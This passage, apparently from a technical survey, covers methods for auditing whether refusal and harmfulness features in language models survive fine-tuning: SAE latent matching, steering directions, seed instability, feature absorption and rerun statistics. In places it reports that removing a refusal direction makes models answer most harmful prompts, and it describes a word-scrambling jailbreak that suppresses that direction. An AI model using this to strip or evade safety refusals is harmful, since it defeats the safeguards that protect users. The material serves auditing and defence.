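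A cosine is never larger than 1, so in this approximation causal similarity can't exceed activation similarity in size. Latents that never fire together therefore score 0. This is also true without the approximation, because removing a latent that isn't firing has no effect, and on every input at least one of the two isn't firing. For example, the mild and severe latents have a causal similarity of 0 even though they push the output in exactly the same direction. Causal similarity measures whether two latents do the same thing on the same inputs. If fine-tuning shifts a refusal latent to different requests, its causal similarity with its earlier self falls, even if it produces the same refusals as before.

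In a real model, J varies with the input, and the linear approximation gets worse the more strongly a latent fires. Suvorikova and colleagues give the example of an output x + Kx³, which has a slope of 1 at x = 0. The approximation at that point predicts that removing a latent of strength 1 lowers the output by 1, but the output actually falls by 1 + K. Removing the latent and measuring the change is safer.

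The definition also works for features from two checkpoints if we measure each feature's effect in its own model. In the linear case, the last factor becomes cos(Jd, J′d′), where J′ and d′ belong to the later model. If fine-tuning only rotated the representation by R and the later weights compensated, then d′ = Rd and J′ = JR⁻¹, so J′d′ = Jd. Causal similarity is then 1, and the auditor can compute it without knowing R.

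### Moving a direction between checkpoints

A more common test takes a direction r of length 1 from checkpoint A and tries it in checkpoint B:

1. On harmless requests, replace B's activation x′ with x′ + αr, where α is the dose, and count the refusals.
2. On harmful requests, replace x′ with x′ − (x′ · r)r, which removes the component along r, and count the refusals.
3. Repeat both steps with random directions of the same length.

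| Adding r causes refusals | Removing r stops refusals | Possible readings |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | B can refuse by way of r, and its refusals depend on it |
| Yes | No | B no longer uses r, or has a backup |
| No | Yes | B needs r but also needs something else, or the dose was too small |
| No | No | r has lost its function, or the feature has moved to another direction |

As the last row shows, this procedure tests the old vector, not the feature. In the rotated toy model, "harmful requests" has moved to the old "chemistry" direction, so adding its former vector would have a different effect. Stecher and colleagues put early decoder directions back into a later model, and those didn't work either. If fine-tuning has already destroyed the refusals, the second step has no refusals to stop, so only adding the vector is informative. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026),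 the best steering setting raised a damaged Llama model's refusal rate to 0.37, compared with 0.92 before the damage.

The random directions show whether any disturbance of that size would have had the same effect. In the undamaged models in that paper, removing the refusal direction cut refusal rates from 0.92–0.99 to 0.02–0.06, while removing a random direction changed nothing. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) reports a similar comparison for adding a direction. A jailbreak that scrambles word order had suppressed the refusal direction in a version of Gemma 2 9B, which then gave harmful answers to 82% of harmful prompts. Adding the direction back cut this to 0%, while adding a random vector of the same length cut it only to 80%.

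The random directions also need the same rule for setting steering strength as the refusal direction. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) reports that random directions rarely steer a model at a fixed strength, but do much better when a learned rule sets the strength for each context. An auditor who tuned the strength only for the refusal direction would overstate the difference between its effect and that of the random directions.

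Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, moved a direction between checkpoints to study a form of sycophancy in which a model gives a wrong answer because the user has suggested it. They subtracted the activations of the Llama 3.1 8B base model from those of a fine-tuned version at one layer, and added the difference to the base model. The altered base model gave the suggested wrong answer on 87% of test items, compared with 78% for the fine-tuned model. Adding a random direction didn't raise the rate. But when the user made no suggestion, the altered base model answered only 40% of the questions correctly, compared with 79% for the fine-tuned model, so the two models did not behave alike in general.

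Another of their experiments shows how a control can go wrong. They swapped the attention patterns of six middle layers between checkpoints from before and after a final stage of reinforcement learning, which moved each model 61 to 73% of the way to the other's susceptibility to suggested answers. In one of the two model families, some random sets of six layers had as large an effect. Those sets included a layer with an important component of the same mechanism. With that layer excluded, all 20 new random sets moved the model less than 30% of the way. A set of "random" latents could likewise include a refusal latent.

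### Refusal directions that outlast further training

The closest thing to a survival test for refusal directions is in *Fail-Closed Alignment*. Coalson and Hong wanted models whose refusals don't depend on any single direction. In each round of training, they searched for a direction that strongly affected refusal when added or removed. They then trained the model to refuse harmful prompts while removing that direction, and all the earlier ones, from its activations. After ten rounds they tried the directions in the final model. The table shows how many of them pushed the share of harmless requests that the model answers below each level, and how many were significantly more active on harmful prompts than on harmless ones:

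| Model | Below 80% answered | Below 50% | Below 10% | More active on harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 5 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 6 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4 | 2 | 2 | 7 |

Without any added direction, these models answered 96 to 98% of ordinary harmless requests, so four to six directions in each model still caused a substantial number of refusals, and two or three caused them almost every time. This is decent evidence that a refusal direction can keep its effect through further training, especially since the model had to refuse without these directions during that training. But the table doesn't give the strength of each direction when Coalson and Hong first found it, so a weak direction may have faded or always been weak. The counts also lack a random baseline.

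The last column is weaker evidence than it looks. In Llama 3 8B, the first five directions had a cosine of 0.07 to 0.08 with the activations on harmful prompts, and at most 0.03 on harmless ones. The other five had cosines of about 0 on both kinds of prompt. At least three of the eight "more active" directions must come from this second group, so the difference can be statistically significant and still tiny. The counts also don't show how many directions were both active and effective. An auditor would want both measurements for each direction.

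### Directions the model no longer uses

A direction can still steer a model that no longer uses it. In a classic example, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) studied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one, by applying it to GPT-2 Medium to reduce toxic text. Each neuron in the model's MLPs adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how strongly the neuron fires, and some of these vectors promote toxic words.

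DPO bypassed the model's toxic vectors without removing them. It cut the toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208, yet the vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their earlier versions. The toxic neurons fired less because many tiny changes in earlier layers had shifted the activations away from the region that triggers them. When Lee and colleagues multiplied the input weights of seven toxic neurons by ten, the score rose to 0.458.

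Later work found that lower activations in toxic neurons explain only a small part of how DPO reduces toxicity. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) set the toxic neurons in four models to their activations after DPO and changed nothing else. This reproduced about 24% of the drop in toxicity in GPT-2 Medium, but only about 3% in Llama 3.1 8B. The vectors themselves again survived DPO almost unchanged, with cosines of 0.99. Most of the effect came from small shifts spread across all the MLP neurons, about half of which moved towards toxicity and half away from it, so an auditor who tested neurons or latents one at a time could miss most of what changed.

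The same could happen to refusal. If fine-tuning stopped a refusal feature from firing, adding its direction might still cause refusals as reliably as before, and an auditor who tested only that would give false reassurance. The auditor can avoid this by also measuring the component along r on harmful and harmless prompts without intervening, and then removing that component, which should change nothing if the model doesn't use the direction.

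### Backups

A removal test can also miss features that the model uses. When Coalson and Hong removed all ten directions from their final Llama model, the share of harmful prompts that got a harmful answer rose only from 0% to 1%. An auditor might conclude that the model didn't use the directions, although five of them were clearly active on harmful prompts and several could cause refusals on their own. A backup mechanism can hide the loss of a feature too. Coalson and Hong suspect that the later rounds produced nonlinear mechanisms that a search for directions can't find. If so, no list of directions would be complete.

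They built this redundancy on purpose. In the original Llama 3 8B, removing one direction was enough to get harmful answers to 92% of harmful prompts. But ordinary choices about training data may also matter. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, fine-tuned a small OLMo 2 model on refusals with more or less varied openings. When every refusal started with the same word, the training updates pushed the activations in similar directions. With more varied openings, the updates were more spread out, and removing a single direction did less damage to refusals. So if a developer rewords the refusals in its training data, removing the old direction may have less effect even though the model is no worse at refusing.

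Re-estimating the direction at each checkpoint can be unreliable. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) requires a refusal direction to pass both the adding and the removing test, and reports that directions recomputed during fine-tuning were unstable and did not reliably pass. It therefore uses one direction computed in advance.

### Doses, prompts and equivalent directions

A feature's effect on the output depends on the dose and the prompts. Joad and colleagues used a dose of 100 for Gemma 2 9B and 2.5 for Llama 3 8B. At these doses, the models refused nearly as often as possible, on both harmless and harmful requests, which may be partly why the 11 refusal directions seemed to work alike. The directions had different effects when removed. Removing the one for safety refusals nearly eliminated those refusals, but the model still refused about 30 to 50% of requests that were too vague or beyond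 its abilities. An auditor should therefore test several doses, including one that matches the size of the component that harmful prompts naturally produce, and cover each kind of refusal that matters.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, raise the more basic objection that behaviour can't single out one direction. If J sends some vector to zero, adding that vector to r leaves the output unchanged in the linear approximation. In the example where the refusal score is x₁ + x₂, the directions (1, 0) and (−2, 3) both raise the score by 1, although their cosine is −0.55. They computed two steering vectors by different methods for each of five traits, including truthfulness, in two models. The cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but their effects on the text differed little. The effects would also be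 similar if both vectors were weak, so the comparison is informative only where each vector clearly changes the text relative to no steering.

A direction can also have a large effect on the output without being what fine-tuning changed. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) discusses an experiment on a model that fine-tuning had made misaligned. Removing one direction from the model's activations cut misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. But that direction was nearly orthogonal to the vector that the fine-tuned weights add (cosine 0.04), and removing it from those weights cut misaligned answers only to 13%.

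If a feature is defined by its effect, all directions with the same effect count as one feature, so within one checkpoint it doesn't matter which of them a method finds. But fine-tuning also changes the later layers, and directions that were equivalent before may not be equivalent afterwards. If the refusal score changes from x₁ + x₂ to x₁ + 2x₂, then (1, 0) still raises it by 1, but (−2, 3) now raises it by 4 instead of 1. Two auditors who started with equally good refusal directions could then disagree about how much the feature had changed.

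## Whether single latents keep an identity at all

Matching latents between checkpoints makes sense only if the same latents would appear when the SAE is retrained on the original model. If latent 4,217 exists only because of its SAE's random initialization, its disappearance after fine-tuning is not evidence that the model changed. Researchers have measured how often latents are this arbitrary by training the SAE again on an unchanged model.

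### The same model with a different random start

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They used the Hungarian algorithm to match latents between SAEs, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs trained on Pythia 160M, with about 33,000 latents each, shared 42% of their latents. Two trained on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents each, shared 30%.

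Most of the remaining latents were "orphans", whose assigned partners were more or less unrelated to them. The cosines therefore formed two clusters, one for orphans and one for latents with close counterparts. Even with nine SAEs for the Pythia model, about 35% of the latents in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight. Orphans can still have clear meanings. One fired on definite articles and similar words in legal text, while its partner fired on punctuation and short connecting words. An auditor therefore can't infer from a latent's clear meaning that another SAE would contain it.

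Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful decomposition of the activations, not a list of the features the model uses. They also question the matches between layers that Balagansky and colleagues reported for Gemma 2, because all of those SAEs started from the same random seed, which may partly explain the matches. Warm starts raise the same problem. They carry one arbitrary dictionary from checkpoint to checkpoint, so a latent can look continuous even though a different seed might never have produced it.

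### Larger dictionaries and more data

The latents an SAE learns also depend on the size of its dictionary. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues compared the decoder directions of latents across dictionaries of different sizes and found no canonical units, as Suvorikova and colleagues put it. A canonical set of features would be unique, complete and indivisible. But a larger SAE may replace one latent with several more specific ones, and a second SAE trained on the latents themselves can break them down further. If an auditor uses 16,000 latents before fine-tuning and 65,000 afterwards, a "harmful request" latent may be replaced by "violence", "weapons" and "fraud" latents even if the model hasn't changed.

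Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of training data instead. They compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million, using Paulo and Belrose's criterion. The table gives their results for Gemma 2 2B with two types of SAE:

| Training tokens | BatchTopK: same partner by encoder and decoder | BatchTopK: both cosines also above 0.7 | ReLU: same partner | ReLU: both cosines also above 0.7 |
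|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 76% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 83% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 85% | 47% |

By 25 million tokens, the SAEs preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the reference did, yet more than half of their latents still failed the full test. Agreement on the partner alone is weak evidence that two latents match. In one such pair, with an average cosine between 0.4 and 0.6, the first latent fired on medical words and the second on mathematical expressions and code. Two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print have the same index number in both dictionaries, which suggests that the SAEs shared a random initialization. With different seeds, the agreement would probably have been even lower.

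Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, found the same gap between different seeds. On a small transformer trained to do modular arithmetic, the reconstruction loss levelled off by the 20th pass through the data, but the similarity between dictionaries kept rising for more than 1,000 passes. It ended at an average cosine of 0.73, which is 2.44 times the score of about 0.30 for random dictionaries in this 128-dimensional space. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports a more extreme case. With limited compute, reconstruction could look finished while the similarity between seeds was still within 1.5% of the random baseline. An auditor therefore can't assume that an SAE that passes a reconstruction check has reproducible latents.

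### Which latents come back

Even if latents have a low average rate of reappearing in other SAEs, the one an auditor cares about may reappear reliably. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active at a time. They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a decoder direction whose cosine similarity with the latent's own was at least 0.7. On average, latents reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, which is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures partly because this test ignores the encoder. The rate varied widely between latents, with about 52% reappearing in at least 95% of the other SAEs and about 10% in at most 5%.

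Removing the stable latents damaged both reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable latents fired less than half as often, typically on fragments of words, punctuation or formatting. Longer training reduced the share of unstable latents only to about 8%. As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Almost none of the resulting latents were stable, although automated descriptions of them could still score well.

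These results weaken the sceptics' case, at least for an auditor who can train several SAEs. The auditor can train them on the checkpoint from before fine-tuning and see how often latent 4,217 reappears. Suppose it appears in 75% of them. A single new SAE would then lack it a quarter of the time even if the model hadn't changed, so its absence from one SAE trained after fine-tuning is weak evidence of a loss. If three new SAEs with independent seeds all lack it, the chance of that on an unchanged model is about 1.6% (0.25³).

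### Following a subspace instead

If single latents are unreliable, an auditor might instead follow the space that a group of them spans. Suppose one SAE has latents along (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another has latents along (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) and (2/3, −1/3, 2/3). No latent in the second set has a cosine above 0.67 with any in the first, so a cutoff of 0.7 would count all three as lost, even though both sets span the same space.

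Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions in the space spanned by one SAE's unstable latents also approximated the space spanned by another's well. They then built artificial data in which 80 features pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time, but the latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, evidently because each SAE divided the plane differently.

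This result covers only the unstable tenth of SAE latents. More than half of the latents recur individually, so it doesn't show that latents in general are unstable while their span is stable. The shared space is also large, with an effective dimension of 59 to 65% of the full activation space. Even a random direction would have about 60% of its squared length inside a subspace of that size, so finding an old refusal latent mostly inside it would show almost nothing.

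Comparing the span of a small group of latents is a sharper test. If ten refusal latents span ten of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction has only about 0.2% of its squared length in their span, so an overlap of 80% after fine-tuning would be good evidence that the group as a whole had survived. But the span doesn't show which feature is which, so the auditor would miss a feature that took over another's direction within the group. In the earlier rotation example, "harmful requests" moved to the old "chemistry" direction while the plane containing both stayed the same.

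For a property chosen in advance, such as refusal, a direction can be computed from labelled prompts. This direction doesn't depend on a dictionary's random initialization, so the same prompts always give the same result.

### Training for consistency

Other researchers regard seed dependence as a fault that better training can reduce. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should routinely report how well their dictionaries agree across seeds. Its score pairs the latents of two SAEs one to one and averages the absolute cosines of the pairs. On Pythia 160M, TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of latents active, reached 0.80. Song and colleagues achieved this by choosing the type of SAE and its settings, without a new training objective.

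An average cosine of 0.80 does not mean that 80% of the latents recurred. If three quarters of the pairs had a cosine of 0.95 and the rest had 0.35, the average would be 0.80. Taking the absolute value also counts a latent pointing in exactly the opposite direction as a perfect match, which would be a serious mistake for a refusal latent. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) also uses absolute cosines to judge its method.

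Agreement was much better for common latents than for rare ones, with an average cosine of 0.96 for those that fired most often and 0.51 for those that fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens. A latent for harmful requests may well be among the rarer ones if the SAE was trained on general text. Latents with similar directions usually had similar meanings. A language model rated the similarity of paired latents' descriptions 8.3 out of 10 when the cosine was above 0.58, and 4.1 when it was between 0.34 and 0.58.

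Studies differ on which SAEs are most consistent. Song and colleagues got their best results from TopK and BatchTopK, whereas Paulo and Belrose found ReLU SAEs more stable than TopK ones. Gerasimov and colleagues also found ReLU more stable, with 81% of its latents recurring almost every time, against 52% for TopK. But at similar sparsity, their ReLU SAE explained only 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK. The choice of score may account for part of the disagreement, because Song and colleagues' ReLU SAE had many latents that rarely fired, and these lowered its average.

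Song and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for expecting consistency. If two dictionaries of m latents reconstruct the data exactly with k active at a time, they must be identical up to order and scale, as long as different sparse codes always give different activations and the data include a suitable set of examples. The theorem uses a set of size

k × (number of ways to choose k latents from m)²

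For 16,384 latents with 64 active, the theorem requires more than 10³⁶⁰ examples, so it can't explain the agreement seen in practice. The paper's results on artificial data are more informative. An SAE with 160 latents for 80 true features recovered those features well (a score of 0.95), but agreement between runs was only 0.77 because each run ended up with different duplicates.

Gerasimov and colleagues made use of this variation by pooling the dictionaries from several seeds, removing near-duplicates, and initializing a new SAE with the latents that recurred most often. After brief further training, the new SAE had more stable latents than an ordinary SAE and explained nearly as much variance. An auditor could do this at each checkpoint, but would have to train several SAEs every time. The procedure would also tend to discard the refusal latent if it is one of the unstable ones.

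*C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) aims for a different kind of consistency, in which one latent represents a concept on every input. This would prevent absorption. Suppose a concept appears with strength 3 on one input and 4 on another. The usual penalty on summed strength is 7 whether one latent represents the concept on both inputs or a different latent does on each. C²R adds a penalty on the length of each latent's list of strengths across a batch. With one latent, that length is √(3² + 4²) = 5. With two, the lengths add up to 3 + 4 = 7, so the penalty favors using one. It applies only to latents with similar directions, so unrelated concepts don't get merged.

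On Gemma 2 2B, C²R reduced the measured absorption rate from 0.19 to 0.07 compared with an ordinary BatchTopK SAE, without making reconstruction worse. That would help with the nerve-agent request, on which the "harmful requests" latent did not activate. But it doesn't address seed dependence, because the figures are averages over five seeds, and five dictionaries can have the same absorption rate without containing the same latents.

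Auditors can also test matched latents by their effects. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting both how many matched pairs have a high cosine similarity and how many pass a test on the model's output. In DINOv2, a vision model, the share that passed the output test rose from layer 6 to layer 11.

### How much drift comes from retraining

An auditor who can't remove the noise can still measure it with a null step. For warm-started SAEs, the auditor trains two copies of the first SAE further in exactly the same way, one on the original model's activations and one on the fine-tuned model's, and compares how far the latents turn in each.

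*Null-step control for SAE feature drift*, the data and code for an anonymous paper, applies this to a model fine-tuned on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It follows five series of checkpoints, some from supervised fine-tuning and some from reinforcement learning, and repeats the null step with about a dozen seeds at each layer. For one type of SAE at layer 18, it reports a "raw share" of 95.1%, or 91.3% after adjusting for frozen latents, which never fire and so barely move in either case.

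The accompanying description doesn't define "share", but it most likely means the drift in the null step divided by the drift in the real step. For example, if latents turned by an average of 0.019 in the null step (measured as 1 minus the cosine) and by 0.020 after fine-tuning, the share would be 95%. On that reading, retraining accounts for nearly all the movement an observer might attribute to fine-tuning. Retraining may also have caused much of the turning that Xu and colleagues saw in latents whose meaning had already settled.

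A share averaged over thousands of latents can hide a few that really moved. The auditor should compare latent 4,217's drift after fine-tuning with its drift in each null step. Suppose there are 12 null steps and the latent moved further after fine-tuning than in any of them. If fine-tuning had made no difference, each of the 13 measurements would have been equally likely to be the largest, so the chance of this result is 1/13, or about 8%. Lowering that figure requires more null steps, however far the latent moved.

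### Fine-tuning the same model twice

The null step measures the noise from the dictionary, but fine-tuning is also partly random. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) repeated each fine-tuning recipe with different seeds and measured how much the results varied, a spread they call the rerun band. They analyzed every model with the same SAEs, which other researchers had trained on the original model, so retraining the dictionary could not add to the differences.

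Their measurement covers the whole dictionary. They ran Qwen3-1.7B on 500 passages of general text and recorded which latents at layer 14 fired together with which latents at layer 22. The 10,000 strongest pairs formed the edges of a graph. The displacement between two models is 1 minus the number of edges their graphs share, divided by the number that appear in either. Besides supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and DPO, they tested GRPO, a form of reinforcement fine-tuning:

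| Model and recipe | Displacement between reruns | Displacement from original model | Runs beyond the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, SFT, 29 steps | 0.034–0.038 | 0.057–0.061 | 5 of 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | 0.022–0.026 | 0.044–0.045 | 4 of 4 |
| Qwen, DPO, 12 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.034 | 3 of 4 |
| Qwen, DPO, 29 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.036 | 1 of 4 |
| Qwen, DPO, 60 steps | 0.029–0.033 | 0.032–0.037 | 3 of 4 |
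| Qwen, light GRPO | 0.035–0.039 | 0.034–0.039 | 0 of 5 |

In the Qwen model, SFT replaced roughly 300 of the 10,000 edges. Two SFT runs with the same recipe differed by about 185 edges, which is more than half the apparent effect of SFT. Still, every run went well beyond the band, and the result held on a second model with a different family of SAEs.

The DPO results are near the edge of the band, so small technical differences can change whether a run falls inside it. Chen and colleagues withdrew a dose effect that appeared in an earlier version of the analysis, where the number of runs beyond the band rose from 0 to 2 to 4 as training got longer. They had built some of the graphs on a different type of GPU, which alone could move a graph about as much as a new seed, and they withdrew the effect after rebuilding the graphs on one type.

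A result inside the band doesn't show that nothing changed. Suppose every run replaces 200 edges, 100 of them the same in all runs and 100 unique to that run. Each run differs from the original by 200 edges. Two runs also differ from each other by 200, because each has 100 new edges that the other lacks and has lost 100 that the other kept. The displacement is exactly as large as the band, even though half of the displacement is systematic. Chen and colleagues therefore call the GRPO result a non-detection. The model had certainly learned something from GRPO, since its accuracy on 100 held-out function-calling tasks rose by 36 percentage points.

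### What a few reruns can prove

SFT's displacement was 17.8 standard deviations beyond the average difference between reruns, but with only four reruns, the smallest p-value the band can give is 1/5. Chen and colleagues prove this limit from the assumption that fine-tuning changes the graph no more than a rerun does. Under that assumption, the original model behaves like one more run, so with k reruns there are k + 1 interchangeable models.

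A model is the odd one out if it is further from each of the others than any two of the others are from each other. When all k runs lie beyond the band, the original model is the odd one out. At most one of the k + 1 models can be the odd one out. If A and C both were, then for any third model G, A would be further from G than C is, and C would be further from G than A is, which is impossible. The models are interchangeable, so each is equally likely to be the odd one out, and the chance that the original model is the odd one out is at most 1/(k + 1).

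This argument doesn't use the size of the gap. Comparing the four reruns in pairs doesn't help either, because all six pairs come from the same four runs. Reaching p = 0.05 takes 19 reruns, all beyond the band. Chen and colleagues later ran 20 for SFT, and all 20 were beyond it, which gives p = 1/21. If only one particular run has to exceed the band, the limit is weaker, at 1/k. The assumption that the runs are interchangeable with the original model is also artificial, since every run starts from that model.

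Comparing two recipes can take less compute. At 29 steps, all four SFT runs had moved further from the original than all four DPO runs. If the recipe made no difference, the chance of complete separation in either direction would be at most 2 × 4! × 4!/8! = 1/35. But the SFT runs used a learning rate ten times higher, so the result applies to these two recipes, not to SFT and DPO in general.

An auditor with only one fine-tuned model has no reruns to compare, so there is no rerun band. The auditor can make some reruns if the developer supplies the data and settings, but without reruns the auditor can't say whether the recipe would produce the same change again. Often the auditor only needs a verdict on the one model. If an unlucky run destroyed the harmfulness feature, that model lacks the feature even if every other run kept it. For this verdict, the auditor needs to know the measurement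 noise, which can be estimated with null steps and fresh SAEs. The rerun band matters when the claim is about the recipe, for example that fine-tuning on customer-service transcripts leaves refusal features intact, or when the developer plans to release a different run from the one the auditor tested.

### A changed graph without a changed mechanism

The displacement caused by SFT is real, but it may not mean that the model computes differently. Of the weight on edges that SFT dropped but the original and all the GRPO models kept, 63% led to a single layer 22 latent that fires on numbers, spaces and markup. When Chen and colleagues switched off the layer 14 latents at the other end of those edges, the effect on the layer 22 latent was no weaker in the SFT model than in the original. The causal link remained even though the latents fired together less strongly.

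They also preregistered a larger test and ran it on 4,816 new prompts, with graphs of 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 edges. First, they disturbed the layer 14 latents that appeared only in the fine-tuned model's graph. With 10,000 edges, this changed the fine-tuned model's output 12 times as much on average, and 3.5 times as much at the median, as disturbing random latents that fired equally often.

That alone doesn't show that fine-tuning made these latents matter. If it had, they should have gained importance in the fine-tuned model, relative to latents found only in the original's graph. With 5,000 and 10,000 edges, they were relatively less important in the fine-tuned model than in the original. With 2,000 edges, the latents from the original's graph failed a preliminary check, so the comparison was not valid. Chen and colleagues therefore stopped describing the change as "rewiring". Similarly,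 a refusal latent whose firing changes by more than the rerun band may still play the same role in refusal.

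## When features split, merge or absorb one another

The Hungarian algorithm gives each old latent at most one successor. This rule has a logical basis. If an old "harmful request" latent were identical to both a later "violence" latent and a later "fraud" latent, those two would be identical to each other, yet they fire on different requests. Cell trackers avoid this contradiction when a cell divides by ending the mother's track and recording her daughters as descendants. An auditor can still ask whether the violence and fraud latents together represent what the old latent did, but one-to-one matching can't be used to test this because it leaves one of them out.

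### Splits

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) first described splitting, in SAEs for a one-layer model. A smaller SAE had one latent for the word "the" in mathematical prose, while a larger one had separate latents for "the" in different branches of mathematics. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues conjectured that the narrow latents are closer to the model's real features, which a small SAE has to lump together. A rival view is that the narrow latents are themselves combinations of simpler features, and that SAEs form them because training rewards using few latents at a time.

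In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied splits using a property with a known right answer, the first letter of a word. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, they found one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". To test for splits, they fitted a linear probe to the single most useful latent, then to the best two, and so on. They scored each probe by F1, which is high only if the probe finds most of the right words and flags few wrong ones, and counted a split if an extra latent raised F1 by more than 0.03. The score for "L" jumped when the probe used a second latent, while the score for "N" hardly changed. Splits were more common in sparser SAEs, which is another reason to keep sparsity the same at every checkpoint.

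Researchers can also trace splits by dropping the one-to-one rule. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs of different sizes on vectors that represent scientific abstracts. They matched each latent in a larger SAE to a parent, the latent in a smaller SAE with the closest direction, so several latents could share a parent. But this procedure assigns a parent even to latents that are entirely new, and *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* reports that larger SAEs do learn such latents. O'Neill and colleagues also found broad latents alongside narrower relatives within a single SAE. A "violence" latent in the later dictionary is therefore weak evidence that "harmful request" has split, since the broad latent may still be there.

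### Absorption

When a latent splits, the resulting latents are easy to recognise. Absorption is harder to spot because the general latent remains but fails to fire on some of the inputs it should cover. In Chanin and colleagues' main example, latent 6510 in an SAE for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B looks like a detector for words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81. On a prompt containing several such words, it fired on all of them except "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fired on that word instead.

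Latent 1085 had a cosine of only 0.12 with a probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the S direction. Removing it changed the model's spelling of "short" far more than removing any other latent. Once Chanin and colleagues had taken the S component out of its direction, removing the rest had no significant effect. The model was still using the fact that "short" starts with S, even though the latent that seemed to represent this fact did not fire.

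They reproduced the effect with artificial data. An SAE with four latents recovered four features perfectly when the features occurred independently. When a specific feature occurred only together with a more general one, the general feature's latent switched off wherever the specific feature was present, as in the nerve-agent example. Harmful requests form this kind of hierarchy, because every request for a nerve agent is also harmful.

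Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. They count a case only if the general latents don't fire at all, a probe on the full activation still identifies the letter correctly, and one other latent has a much larger effect than the rest. They think this makes their rates too low, since the general latent may fire weakly or several latents may share the absorbed feature. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, where attention has moved the letter information to another token.

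If the SAE for the later checkpoint has more feature absorption than the SAE for the earlier one, a harmfulness latent will seem to have stopped responding to certain requests, even if a refit probe still classifies them as harmful.

### What one-to-one matching reports

The size of the error depends on how evenly a latent splits. Define a latent's energy as the mean of its squared strength over the test set. Suppose a parent has energy E, and each child fires exactly as strongly as the parent did on its own part of the inputs and never elsewhere. A child with share s of the energy then has

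activation similarity = sE / √(E × sE) = √s

Suvorikova and colleagues prove this as part of a more general result. If the parent fired with strength 1 on ten requests, seven about violence and three about fraud, the similarities are √0.7 = 0.84 for violence and √0.3 = 0.55 for fraud. The table shows what an auditor would record with the thresholds from Stecher and colleagues (0.5) and Horn and Elliott (0.8). Both studies used Pearson correlation, which is close to activation similarity for latents that rarely fire.

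| Split | Similarity to parent | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70/30 | 0.84 and 0.55 | Larger child inherits the track, smaller one counts as new | Same |
| 50/50 | 0.71 each | One child inherits the track, the other counts as new | Parent counts as lost |
| Five equal parts | 0.45 each | Parent counts as lost, with five new latents | Same |

A child passes a threshold t only if its share is at least t², which is 25% for a threshold of 0.5 and 64% for 0.8. The five-way split therefore looks like a loss at either threshold, although the model has lost nothing.

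The 70/30 split can falsely reassure an auditor later. The track continues on the violence latent, so if the next round of fine-tuning destroys the fraud latent, the track stays intact and the auditor reports that the harmfulness feature survived. When two latents with 70% and 30% of the energy merge, the numbers are the same in reverse, so the larger one keeps its track and the smaller one is counted as dead. Absorption is the hardest of the three to detect, because a general latent that loses 20% of its energy to a specific one still has a similarity of √0.8 ≈ 0.89 with its earlier self, which passes both thresholds.

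### Dividing a latent among its successors

Suvorikova and colleagues replace the one-to-one assignment with optimal transport, the mathematics of moving goods from a set of sources to a set of destinations as cheaply as possible. Applied to two checkpoints, the method has four steps:

1. Compute each latent's energy on the test set and divide it by the total for its dictionary. The result is the latent's mass, written aⱼ for old latent j and bₖ for new latent k.
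2. Set the cost of moving mass from j to k at 2 × (1 − activation similarity). The cost therefore runs from 0 to 2.
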